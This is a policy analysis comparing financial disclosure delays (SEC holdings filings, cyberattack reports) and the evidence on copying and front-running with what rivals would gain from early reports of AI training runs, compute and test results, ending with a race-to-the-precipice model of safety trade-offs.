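Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyberattack on Form 8-K, the form for major corporate events, within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. An attack is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company may decide this well after it discovers the attack, but it must do so without unreasonable delay. It has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and the likely effect on its business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

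Only the US Attorney General can grant a company more time, after finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A company can't get a delay merely because the news would embarrass it or help a competitor. The delay can last 30 days and be extended by another 30, then by 60 more in extraordinary national-security cases. On 19 April 2024, AT&T learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim.

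### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Regulator deadline | Publication deadline | Level of detail | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13F | End of quarter | 45 days | On filing | Each holding, with the manager's name | Confidential treatment on request |
| Form N-PORT, in force | End of fund's quarter | 60 days, for all three months | On filing, third month only | Complete portfolio | Up to 5% of the portfolio unnamed for up to a year |
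| Form N-PORT, 2026 proposal | End of each month | 45 days | 60 days after quarter's end, third month only | Complete portfolio | Same as above |
| Schedule 13D | Passing 5% of a company's shares | 5 business days | On filing | Investor, stake and plans | Schedule 13G for investors not seeking control |
| Rule 13f-2, from 2028 | End of month | 14 days | About a month after month's end | Totals for each company | No report below the thresholds |
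| Large corporate bond trades | Trade | 15 minutes, to FINRA | At once; exact size after about six months | Price and capped size | Smaller trades show their exact size |
| Large swap trades | Trade | As soon as practicable, to a data repository | 15 minutes to 24 hours later | Price and capped size | No delay for smaller trades |
| Discount window loans | Loan | None, since the Fed is the lender | About two years | Borrower, amount, rate and collateral | Fed chair can publish earlier |
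| Form PF | End of quarter or year; severe losses | 60 or 120 days; 72 hours for severe losses | Never | Combined statistics only | Small advisers don't file |
| Form 8-K, cyberattacks | Company finds the attack material | 4 business days | On filing | Nature, scope, timing and effect | Attorney General can delay by up to 120 days |

### Why the delays differ in length

The delays differ in length partly because some information can hurt a firm for longer. A dealer can often offset the risk of a large swap within hours, while a fund may need months to build a position. Depositors might panic over a loan that their bank took out last week, but they are unlikely to worry about one from two years ago.

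The delay also depends on who loses money while the information is secret. Shareholders who sell to an activist at the old price, or investors who buy shares in a company that has not yet reported a serious hack, make a bad trade that disclosure would have prevented. The SEC therefore gives the activist and the hacked company only days to disclose. The public mainly wants details of discount window loans to check whether the Fed lent sensibly, and it can still do that two years later.

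Regulators can publish sooner if they leave out the most sensitive detail. FINRA can release bond prices immediately because it hides the size of the largest trades, and the Fed can publish its total lending every week because the total doesn't identify any bank.

These considerations help explain why one rule allows minutes and another allows years, but they don't explain the exact numbers. The SEC took the 45 days for Form 13F from the deadline it was setting for another form. For mutual funds, it adopted a 30-day deadline in 2016, a quarterly schedule in 2019 and 30 days again in 2024, and then proposed 45 days in 2026. The SEC had a different chair each time, and the funds' need for secrecy is very unlikely to have changed that often.

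## Do the financial delays prevent copying and front-running?

Delays seem to protect funds from front-running better than from copying. Most of the evidence comes from choices the rules leave to managers, such as when to file and which holdings to ask to hide.

### When managers choose to file

Most managers use most of the 45 days they are allowed. Christoffersen and colleagues studied filings from 1999 to 2012 and found that half had arrived by day 43 and 83 percent by day 45.

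Slow paperwork is a poor explanation for this rush at the deadline, because managers filed later over those 14 years even though better software should have sped up the work. In the years up to 2006, 47 percent of forms had arrived by day 43, but only 42 percent had in the years after. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, waited longest. Thirty percent of their forms arrived on day 45, compared with 16 percent for other institutions. By the end of the period, about 60 percent of hedge funds' forms took 45 days or more.

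A manager might delay disclosure to prevent copying, to finish trading before others can front-run it, or to hide how many votes it has gathered at a company. Christoffersen and colleagues tried to tell these motives apart.

The researchers first tested for copying and front-running together. Suppose a fund bought an airline's shares in the spring. If readers of its filing buy them too, they push up the price, which hurts the fund if it plans to buy more in the summer and helps it if it plans to sell. A fund that worries about its readers should therefore file later when it plans to keep trading in the same direction. The researchers calculated how closely each institution's trades in one quarter matched its trades in the next. This correlation did not predict the filing delay for any type of institution.

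To separate front-running from copying, Christoffersen and colleagues looked at money flowing in and out of funds. When clients withdraw money from an index fund, the fund has to sell a slice of everything it owns. An imitator has no reason to copy those sales, but a front-runner who knows the holdings can sell first. The Investment Company Institute has warned that outsiders could combine knowledge of a fund's holdings with the timely estimates of its cash flows that they can already get. Christoffersen and colleagues found that institutions filed their holdings reports later after large flows. The effect was stronger for withdrawals, which make trades easier to predict because a fund can sell only what it already has. It appeared only at index-like and other passive institutions, whose next trades are the easiest to guess.

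A record date is the day that determines which shareholders may vote at a coming company meeting. Hedge funds and active managers filed later when they had added to their holdings in a quarter with a record date, so companies learned later about the votes these funds had gained. The effect was small, and for votes on mergers it appeared in only some versions of the analysis.

The finding that copying doesn't motivate delay is weaker than it sounds, because the test compares each institution with itself over time. It can't detect fear of imitators in a hedge fund that files on day 45 every quarter, and many hedge funds do roughly that. The result on flows may also reflect the extra trades to reconcile when flows are large, rather than fear of front-running, although that should slow down hedge funds as well. Christoffersen and colleagues also point out that they measured concern about front-running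 and can't say whether anyone would have traded ahead of a fund that filed sooner.

### What the hidden holdings earn

In August 2007 the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw filed a blank Form 13F. It requested confidential treatment for its whole portfolio, arguing that others were copying its strategies and could front-run its large positions. The SEC refused in October, and the firm then disclosed 3,991 positions worth $79 billion. Although the request failed, it kept the portfolio secret for 76 days past the normal deadline.

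*Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, collects the holdings that managers left off their original forms between 1999 and 2007 and revealed later. Hedge funds made up about 30 percent of institutions but accounted for 56 percent of these confidential filings.

The hidden stocks did better than the ones the same funds disclosed on time. Over 12 months, their abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond those of a comparable portfolio, were higher by 5.2 to 7.5 percent a year, depending on the method of comparison. Aragon, Hertzel and Shi (2013), in *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?*, also found positive abnormal returns on confidential positions. They add that managers more often seek secrecy for shares that are hard to trade, where front-running does the most damage.

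Hedge funds also took longer to build their hidden positions, which peaked on average nearly eight months after the first quarter-end, compared with just under three months for ordinary holdings. The hidden positions grew on average to more than six times their initial size, and a 45-day delay would have exposed many of them while the funds were still building them. In 73 percent of cases, the fund had already sold the position by the time it became public, so imitators could no longer copy a current holding.

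The return gap doesn't measure the value of secrecy, because managers choose what to hide. It may show only that they hide their best ideas, which might have performed just as well if disclosed. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues could see only quarter-end positions, and they couldn't rule out that funds had offset some of these holdings with short positions or derivatives that don't appear on the form.

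Their evidence on refused requests comes closer to an experiment. When the SEC turned down a request within 180 days and forced the fund to disclose, the share price rose by about 1 percent. When funds disclosed voluntarily after a similar wait, the price didn't move significantly. For a fund that still wants to buy a million shares at $50, a 1 percent rise adds $500,000 to the cost. However, the SEC doesn't refuse requests at random. It was more likely to refuse those for large positions, which are probably bigger news however they are disclosed.

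A fund may also be secretive without having anything valuable to protect. *Does Secrecy Signal Skill?* (Kuzmina, Kelly and Gorovyy, 2020) uses one large investor's private ratings of how openly 192 hedge funds dealt with their clients between 2006 and 2009. The secretive funds did no better than the open ones in good times and significantly worse during the financial crisis, which suggests that they had been taking extra risks. The study concerns secrecy toward clients rather than rivals, but it is still a reason for caution about the hidden holdings, because the data on those end in 2007, before a crash could reveal such risks.

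### What happens when a fund starts to file

*The impact of portfolio disclosure on hedge fund performance* (Shi, 2017) compared hedge funds' returns with those of other funds before and after the manager grew past the $100 million filing threshold. It found that returns fell once filing began. The funds' returns also moved more closely with those of funds that had the same investment style, as one would expect if those funds were copying. The fall was concentrated among funds that had to reveal a large share of their assets or that held hard-to-trade shares. An earlier version, *The Impact of Portfolio Disclosure on Hedge Fund Performance, Fees, and Flows* (Shi, 2011), estimated the loss at about 4 percent a year.

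If that is right, the delay doesn't protect these funds very well, because they had the full 45 days and lost money anyway.

But managers often cross the threshold after a period of good returns, which don't last. Larger funds also find it harder to invest all their money in their best ideas. Shi considered this effect of size and concluded that it can't account for the whole drop. It is hard to tell how much of the drop disclosure caused, because funds have to start disclosing when they grow.

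### Does copying pay after the wait?

*Copycat Funds* (Frank, Poterba and colleagues, 2004) simulated funds that bought whatever a small group of expensive mutual funds disclosed in the 1990s, when the law required disclosure only twice a year. After expenses, the copies matched or beat the originals. The paper also notes that copying can help the fund that did the research, if the imitators' purchases drive up the price of shares it already owns.

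Verbeek and Wang (2013), in *Better than the original?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale and found that the average copy performed about as well as the fund it copied. According to a CFA Institute summary (2013), the copies trailed by 0.01 percentage points per month before costs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and were ahead by 0.02 points after trading costs and fees.

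An imitator working from old information gets nearly the same return as the fund it copies, without paying for any research. This may be less alarming for the fund industry than it looks. If the average fund's latest trades add nothing, a copy that misses them loses nothing, and its small advantage comes from lower fees. The average fund may have had little worth copying. *Detecting Superior Mutual Fund Managers*, by Phillips, Pukthuanthong and Rau, cites research by Fama and French which found that American equity mutual funds earned about 0.85 percent a year less than a standard benchmark model predicts.

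Phillips and colleagues looked for copycats among American mutual funds from 1991 to 2013. They counted a fund as a copycat if, for at least two periods in a row, at least 75 percent of its portfolio changes matched those another fund had made one period earlier. They found few, about 50 in a typical year of the 1990s and about 19 between 2004 and 2013, although the number of funds grew fivefold over the whole period.

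Most of these imitators were small funds with poor returns and departing clients. They picked targets that had recently done well. In the first year the targets beat the benchmark by about 2.5 percent, while the copies fell short of it by 0.6 percent. Over the following years the targets' advantage shrank to 0.4 percent and the copies' shortfall grew to 3.2 percent. Phillips and colleagues conclude that if some managers have superior skill, it probably rests on private information that goes stale in less than a quarter. In that case, much of the protection from a delay of 45 or 60 days would come from the information losing its value before it is published.

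However, their method detects only funds that copy almost an entire portfolio. A competent imitator would read many portfolios and take a few good ideas from each.

The better imitators seem to choose which of their competitors' trades to copy. In *Copycat Skills and Disclosure Costs*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2021) used the SEC website's logs of who opens which filing to see which investment firms had read their competitors' Forms 13F. They explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the trades of firms that had read a competitor's filing were about 22 percent more correlated with that competitor's trades than those of firms that hadn't. The copied trades went on to beat the other trades in the same filings by 5.5 percent a year. The most successful imitators also read many company accounts, so they were doing their own research as well as copying.

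Cao, Du and colleagues also found that funds with more imitators did worse afterward. The damage was greatest when the fund took several quarters to build its positions and when the imitators were skilled. They found no damage when there were no skilled imitators. Firms that opened the filings soonest did more harm than later ones, and automated copying did relatively little harm.

The logs don't record why somebody opened a filing. A firm that looks up a competitor's holdings may already be studying the same shares. And if imitators are drawn to funds at the peak of their success, as Phillips and colleagues found, some of those funds would have declined even without imitators.

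These results also make copying harder to distinguish from front-running. An imitator who buys a share while the original fund is still buying it does the same harm as a front-runner, whatever the motive. The harm was greatest for positions that funds built slowly, which suggests that much of the measured cost of copying comes from these overlapping purchases and that a longer delay could prevent it. The results provide much less evidence about whether a fund loses anything when others copy a position it has finished building.

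### When mutual funds had to publish twice as often

In 2004 the SEC began requiring mutual funds to publish their portfolios four times a year instead of twice, with a 60-day delay. Researchers have treated this as a natural experiment because the change applied to every fund at once.

Several studies found more imitation. Verbeek and Wang's hypothetical copycat portfolios did significantly better relative to their targets after 2004. Phillips and colleagues found that the number of actual copycats rose from about 11 a year to about 19. They also cite two studies of the funds being copied or front-run. Parida and Teo found that the advantage of funds with a strong previous year shrank by 0.17 to 0.20 percentage points a month, or a little over 2 percentage points a year, and attributed this to front-running by followers. Shive and Yun found that hedge funds traded more ahead of mutual funds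 whose clients were adding or withdrawing money.

Agarwal, Mullally and colleagues found in *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance* (2015) that more frequent disclosure also had a benefit, making shares that mutual funds owned heavily easier to trade. When more people know what informed investors hold, they can trade with less fear that the other side knows something they don't.

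Other traders may not have caused the fall in returns. *Better Kept in the Dark?* (Dyakov, Harford and Qiu, 2017) argues that the same rule changed the managers' own incentives, because clients who see a portfolio more often may reassess the manager's skill more often. A manager who worries about this might invest differently, which could lower returns even if nobody copied any trades.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how long a delay should be, because it shows the effect of publishing portfolios more often. Some of the extra exposure would have remained even if the SEC had lengthened the delay at the same time.

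### How managers use the rule

Some funds may profit from their imitators. Stephen Brown of New York University and Christopher Schwarz of the University of California, Irvine, found that trading jumps around hedge funds' filing dates, but that the disclosed shares earned no higher return in the long run, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Stephen Brown's research on hedge fund filings*. Christoffersen and colleagues report that Brown and Schwarz also observed that a fund can sell its shares to imitators as they rush to buy.

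A fund can also alter its published portfolio by filing an incorrect form and fixing it later. Managers are supposed to file a restatement when they discover a mistake, and they don't need permission, as they do for confidential treatment. *Hedge Funds' Misreporting* (Cao, Da and colleagues, 2024) studied restatements by 1,673 hedge fund companies and found them about as common as confidential filings, at roughly 3.4 percent of forms. The study excluded corrections that looked technical or came from firms so large that errors are likely, which left 921 suspicious ones.

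Shares that managers had left out and then added earned an abnormal return of 13 percent a year between the end of the quarter and the correction, or about 3 percent over a full quarter. Where managers had overstated a holding and later corrected it, the figure was 9.8 percent a year. If these were honest mistakes, the affected shares should have performed like any others. Overstating a holding would help a fund that is selling gradually and doesn't want to alarm the market. Mutual funds and pension funds showed no such returns on their restatements.

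The pattern is suspicious, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The same researchers gave 5.9 percent for added holdings and 13.4 percent for reduced ones in an earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, so the estimates have changed a lot between drafts. Managers may also be quicker to notice an omission when the missing share has just jumped in price. Cao, Da and colleagues also compared funds' true portfolios with the ones first reported, and found no statistically significant average difference in returns over the next quarter. Some managers probably misreport on purpose, but the typical misreport doesn't hide anything very profitable.

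Funds may also change their portfolios to make them look better just before the date when they must record their holdings, a practice called window dressing. *Can disclosure decrease price efficiency?* (2018) reports that share price movements reverse 28 percent more than usual in the 30 days after those dates, and that mutual fund managers are more likely to undo trades they began on those dates. A longer publication delay wouldn't prevent this, because managers are preparing for the recording date, regardless of when the holdings are published.

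A delay also creates a valuable secret, and some people may learn it early. Institutional Investor's *Investors Seem to Know About Activist Campaigns Before They Happen* describes research by Flugum, Lee and Souther on the ten days that activist investors used to have before filing Schedule 13D. Using the SEC's website logs, they found that other investors looked up an activist's targets during that window, as if somebody had told them. Trading in those companies also increased, by about 0.5 percent of all their shares. If the researchers are right, the delay let a few favored investors buy shares from people who didn't know about the campaign.

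### Predicting trades from old portfolios

Better software may make any fixed delay less effective, since a trader who can predict a fund's next move doesn't have to wait for the filing. The SEC raised this concern in its 2026 proposal with little evidence. *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026), published the same month, provides some evidence for it.

They trained a fairly simple neural network on the holdings of 1,706 actively managed mutual funds from 1990 to 2023. For each fund, they trained it on 20 quarters of data, including market conditions and the activity of similar funds, then used it to predict whether the fund would increase, reduce or maintain its position in each stock over the next eight quarters. Its predictions were correct 71 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the fund's most common action.

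The trades that the network could predict were the least worth copying, which makes the result less worrying for copying than it looks. Shares in which funds' trades were hardest to predict outperformed those in which trades were easiest to predict by about 4.2 percent a year. Managers with the least predictable trades also outperformed the most predictable managers, by 0.79 percent over four quarters. An imitator relying on the network would end up copying the routine part of each portfolio.

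A front-runner can profit from a mediocre fund's routine sale as easily as from a brilliant fund's, but needs to know roughly when the fund will trade and how much. The network in *Mimicking Finance* predicts neither, as Reuter (2025) points out in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*. Reuter also repeats a question ChatGPT raised about the paper, which is how much of the network's accuracy comes from positions the fund didn't trade. Outsiders also may not see a mutual fund's quarter-end portfolio for 60 days, by which time two thirds of the quarter they want to predict is over.

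Reuter also doubts that unpredictable trading is a sign of skill. When clients add or withdraw money, a fund may be forced into predictable trades that lower its returns, even if its manager is excellent. If so, the funds whose trades the network predicts most easily would be the same passive or cash-strapped ones that Christoffersen and colleagues found filing late, and better prediction could hurt them most.

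### What is established and what is disputed

There is fairly strong evidence that news of an unfinished purchase can raise its cost, particularly for shares that are hard to trade. Prices rise after requests for confidentiality are refused, and managers' decisions about what to hide also support this conclusion. No single delay suits every position, because forty-five days is more than an index fund needs to sell a slice of its holdings but far less than a hedge fund needs for a stake that it builds over eight months.

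Researchers still disagree about copying. Shi and the study of website logs both found that disclosure costs funds money even after the delay, while Phillips and colleagues and Brown and Schwarz found that imitators gain little from copying. Both could be true, since imitators can push up the price of a fund's remaining purchases without making a lasting profit. In that case, the fund's loss comes from its unfinished trades, and there is still no good estimate of what it loses when others copy a finished portfolio. None of these studies measured whether managers then cut back on research, as the SEC fears.

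The best length for a delay is unknown. The studies don't show whether 30 days would protect funds nearly as well as 45, or whether 90 would protect them much better. The Form 13F deadline has never changed, so nobody has been able to compare managers under a shorter or longer one. The studies instead compare funds that file with funds that don't, hidden holdings with disclosed ones, and reporting twice a year with reporting four times.

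## What would rivals gain from early news of a training run or test result?

Researchers have compared funds that disclose with funds that don't, but nobody has done the same for AI laboratories, so the evidence on what rivals would gain is indirect. It comes from the reasons companies give for secrecy, how long past secrets lasted, and how quickly followers catch up with the leaders.

Early news could show a rival that something is possible, how another company did it, or when to hurry because another company is about to release a model or pull ahead. The value of each fact also depends on what the rival could find out anyway. The timings below are rough judgments:

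| Fact | Main gain for a rival | How soon it could act | What it may know already |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run has begun | When to hurry | Weeks, if it has a model nearly ready | Rumors, announcements, published roadmaps |
| Total compute | Whether progress came from spending or from better methods | Months, at its next run | Very rough estimates |
| Hardware and location | Where chips and power are going | Months or years | Satellite images, building permits, chip sales |
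| Architecture and methods | How it was done | Weeks to months | Open models, papers, new hires, leaks |
| Benchmark scores | What is possible | Months | Everything, once the model is on sale |
| Dangerous-capability results | What is possible | Months | Little before release |
| Use inside the company | When to hurry | At once | Little |

### How long leads and secrets last

A rival that would have caught up in four months anyway can gain at most about four months from early news. Several groups now measure how long catching up takes, mostly by comparing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls.

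Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long before an open-weight model's release a closed model on the market first reached the same score. The best open-weight model in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Other flagship releases were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo) behind. Epoch AI, a research organization, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

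The leading closed developers are closer to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. Three weeks later, a new Anthropic model overtook Google's on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). When companies are this close, a few weeks' notice of a rival's training run or test result could decide who is ahead.

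All these figures compare released models. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between companies' private models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that a job at a frontier developer is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck says the median answer from company staff who answered the same question was similar.

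The guess covers only information that helps make AI go well, so it doesn't measure what a competitor would gain. A competitor would care more about commercial secrets, which Buck thinks make up most of what employees know and outsiders don't. But a competitor may be even better connected than Buck, who is a well-connected outsider. Some companies are good at following rumors about each other, and researchers occasionally tell Buck things that sound like leaks of important proprietary information.

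Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink for now because competition forces companies to release models quickly. But the advantage could later grow a great deal if one company pulled ahead by using its own models for research. A company with a secure lead would have less reason to sell its best model, so outsiders would learn about it later or never.

### What a few months are worth

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that developers recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He concluded that "every week of delay" shortens this period (quoted in Willison, 2026).

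Suppose a model earns $100 million a week above its running costs for 20 weeks, and almost nothing after that. The company then has $2 billion to cover the cost of training. If early news lets a rival release an equally good model three weeks sooner, the company loses $300 million, or 15 percent of that amount. If the rival has nothing ready to release, the company loses nothing from the news.

Ball objected to government limits on who could buy new models. A reporting duty doesn't keep a model off the market, so his argument applies to it only if the report helps competitors reach the market sooner. In the passage Willison quotes, Ball gives no figure for the share of the cost that companies recover this way.

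But the worry about margins is common in the industry. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that two Chinese open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They argue that if such models stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the price, it would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' margins.

Customers would pay less in that case, so they would gain part of what a developer loses to faster imitation. Bommasani and colleagues list competition among the things greater transparency can advance. The public loses if imitation becomes so quick that nobody wants to pay for the original research, or if companies respond by skimping on safety.

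### News that a run has begun

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck. A competitor that had known this in 2022 would have had those months to prepare. Companies now release models much sooner after training, so the same news would give less warning.

A competitor can respond by rushing out its own model only if that model is nearly ready, and it may have to cut its tests short. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes such rushed releases as a common response to a rival's announcement, though it is hard to know how often companies would have rushed anyway.

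A start date alone would also probably not surprise anyone, since leading developers can assume that their competitors are always training something. Nine of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* published some kind of roadmap for upcoming models, features or products. An expected end date would be more useful to a rival because it narrows down when the next release will come.

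### Compute, hardware and location

Google has given unusually specific reasons for keeping its compute figures secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes the company as saying that FLOP counts and a model's parameters "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the architecture and training data. Google also said that attackers might use the figures to reverse-engineer the model.

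Parameters, for this purpose, are the model's weights. A common rule of thumb for pretraining shows how a competitor could combine the numbers:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If a company reports 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a rival knows that the model has 500 billion parameters, the rival can work out that the company trained it on about 20 trillion tokens (word fragments). Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count. From the FLOP count alone, the rival can't tell a large model trained on little data from a small one trained on a lot. Later training stages, which the formula doesn't cover, make these inferences even less certain. Google's objection is therefore strong against a rule that requires companies to disclose all of these facts, but much weaker against one that requires only total compute.

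The compute total could still help a rival decide where to spend its money. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the public needs compute figures to tell whether AI is improving because companies use more chips or because they have better methods. Competitors would also like to know this, because if a much better model took no more compute than its predecessor, a better method exists and is worth looking for.

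Outsiders can't easily work this out at present. Ritchie reports that independent estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that half of the models on the chart she discusses have no estimate. The gaps are worst for the newest leading models. The companies already have the numbers because they need them for regulators.

A company sometimes reveals the total compute used in a training run by publishing other figures. Meta disclosed that pretraining for Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so if Meta's chips averaged 40 percent of that, the total was around 10²⁵ FLOP.

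Companies have nevertheless become more secretive about their models. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The average fell partly because the index covered a different set of companies and asked harder questions, 55 of them new. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, with OpenAI falling from 49 to 35 and Mistral from 55 to 18. AI21 Labs gave a FLOP count in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training runs.

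Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This is good evidence that companies value secrecy, but it doesn't show how much publication would hurt them. They also have legal reasons to keep quiet. The index's researchers point out that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that reporting a model's risks could make a company easier to sue.

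IBM answered every question about its data, compute and other resources, apparently without disaster. But it estimates that its Granite model cost $10 million, while AI Frontiers put the cost of a frontier run at close to $1 billion in 2025. A company that spends about a hundred times as much on a model has more to lose if rivals imitate it.

Large computing sites are difficult to hide because they show up in satellite images and often need building permits and new power lines. Epoch AI keeps public data on AI data centers and chip sales, and nine companies in the index named their compute provider. A rival can use this to guess who will soon have the capacity for a large run, and perhaps to order its own chips earlier. But it can't tell from a satellite image whether the computers inside are training a new model or serving customers.

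The exact location of a training run is more useful to a thief or saboteur than to a competing laboratory. The risk of theft or sabotage doesn't end after 45 days if the company keeps using the same building.

### Architecture and methods

OpenAI's o1 model shows how long a method can stay secret and how quickly rivals can follow. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, to teach the model to reason at length before it answers. Buck notes that the project behind o1, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, and that OpenAI released the model ten months later, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, 130 days behind o1 by Raschka's measure.

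If a rule had made OpenAI publish the method 45 days after the end of November 2023, and followers had again needed 130 days, they would have had a comparable model in late May 2024, more than three months before OpenAI released its own. This estimate probably exaggerates the danger, because the method was still unfinished in 2023 and competitors learned a lot from using the final product. But a working description of a new method is the most valuable thing a developer could disclose to its rivals, especially if they can add it to a model they have already trained.

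Such secrets may be rare. Buck cites the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Anthropic and OpenAI already knew them when Google DeepMind published them. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the training method behind o1. A company can thus underestimate or overestimate what its rivals know, so a regulator can't easily rely on its word about which disclosures would be damaging.

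Open-weight models also reveal a good deal about how companies train models, though their developers usually don't disclose the mix of training data. Some methods also get out through theft. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers.

### Benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities

Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it themselves within days. Twelve of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* published capability results, but only four reported pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Competitors would therefore gain most from scores a company had to publish while the model was still internal.

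Rivals learn from a high score that a capability is within reach. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever recorded. But OpenAI can hardly have trained its model in response to Anthropic's results, since both appeared in the same month, so Anthropic's closest competitor evidently didn't need the news to make such a jump.

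More distant competitors have had the news since April but have not caught up quickly. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading one, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks, but it only got as far as a model from the previous November on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

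By October a newer version was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove the gap has widened. But knowing that a jump is possible seems worth much less than knowing how to make it.

Network defenders need the same results quickly. AISI regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. If the gap is 4 to 7 months, waiting until 45 days after a closed model's release to publish the results would use up between a fifth and two fifths of that time. A short report that leaves out the model's attack methods could warn defenders while giving competitors and criminals little to copy.

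### Use inside the company

If a company reports that its newest model does much of the company's research, a rival learns that the company may be about to speed up. Without access to the model, the rival still can't copy it.

How much a rival gains depends heavily on how detailed the news is. A rival learns almost nothing from a statement that staff use a model widely, because every large developer's staff use AI. A measured speed-up, or a list of the research tasks the model can do unaided, would show the rival where to direct its own efforts and how much time it has left.

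### Copying from a released model

A competitor can learn from a model without any report, through a technique called distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The competitor needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough access to collect the answers, but it doesn't need to know the original's architecture, data or FLOP count.

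Buck thinks developers of open-weight models have probably relied substantially on distillation. If so, they are further behind in method than the gap of a few months in test scores suggests. A company that can copy the leader's answers may still be unable to produce the next improvement itself.

Delaying publication doesn't prevent distillation, because the copying starts when the model goes on sale. A developer can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer can use the model or by hiding its intermediate reasoning. It can also keep the model internal, but it would then give up the revenue that Ball describes. For a released model, a delay protects only what competitors can't learn by using the model, mainly the training methods and the plans for the next model.

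### Does knowing about rivals make a race more dangerous?

News about competitors could also change how careful companies are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

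A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e is the enmity between them. In a disaster, every team gets zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) highlights this assumption because it means all teams suffer equally.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth at most s − Δ, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up will cut its safety and win whenever es is greater than Δ. To stay ahead, the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

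Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, in which teams know only their own capability or not even that. They found that more information generally means more danger. For two teams with e = 1, and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to either 1 or 2, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
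| No capabilities, even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Much of the added danger comes from teams learning how capable they themselves are. Real developers already know roughly how good their own models are, so publication would move them only from the middle row to the bottom one. That move adds nothing to the risk in one column and about 8 percentage points in the other. With less enmity, publication can make the race safer. If e is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 1, the risk falls from 56 to 42 percent, because a leader who knows it is far ahead can be more careful.

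The model also has only one race and one decision, so nobody can slow down on condition that others do the same. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh allows for this. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes it, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A company that can speed up for six months before anyone notices can gain a six-month lead by breaking an understanding to go slowly, but it gains very little if others notice within two weeks.

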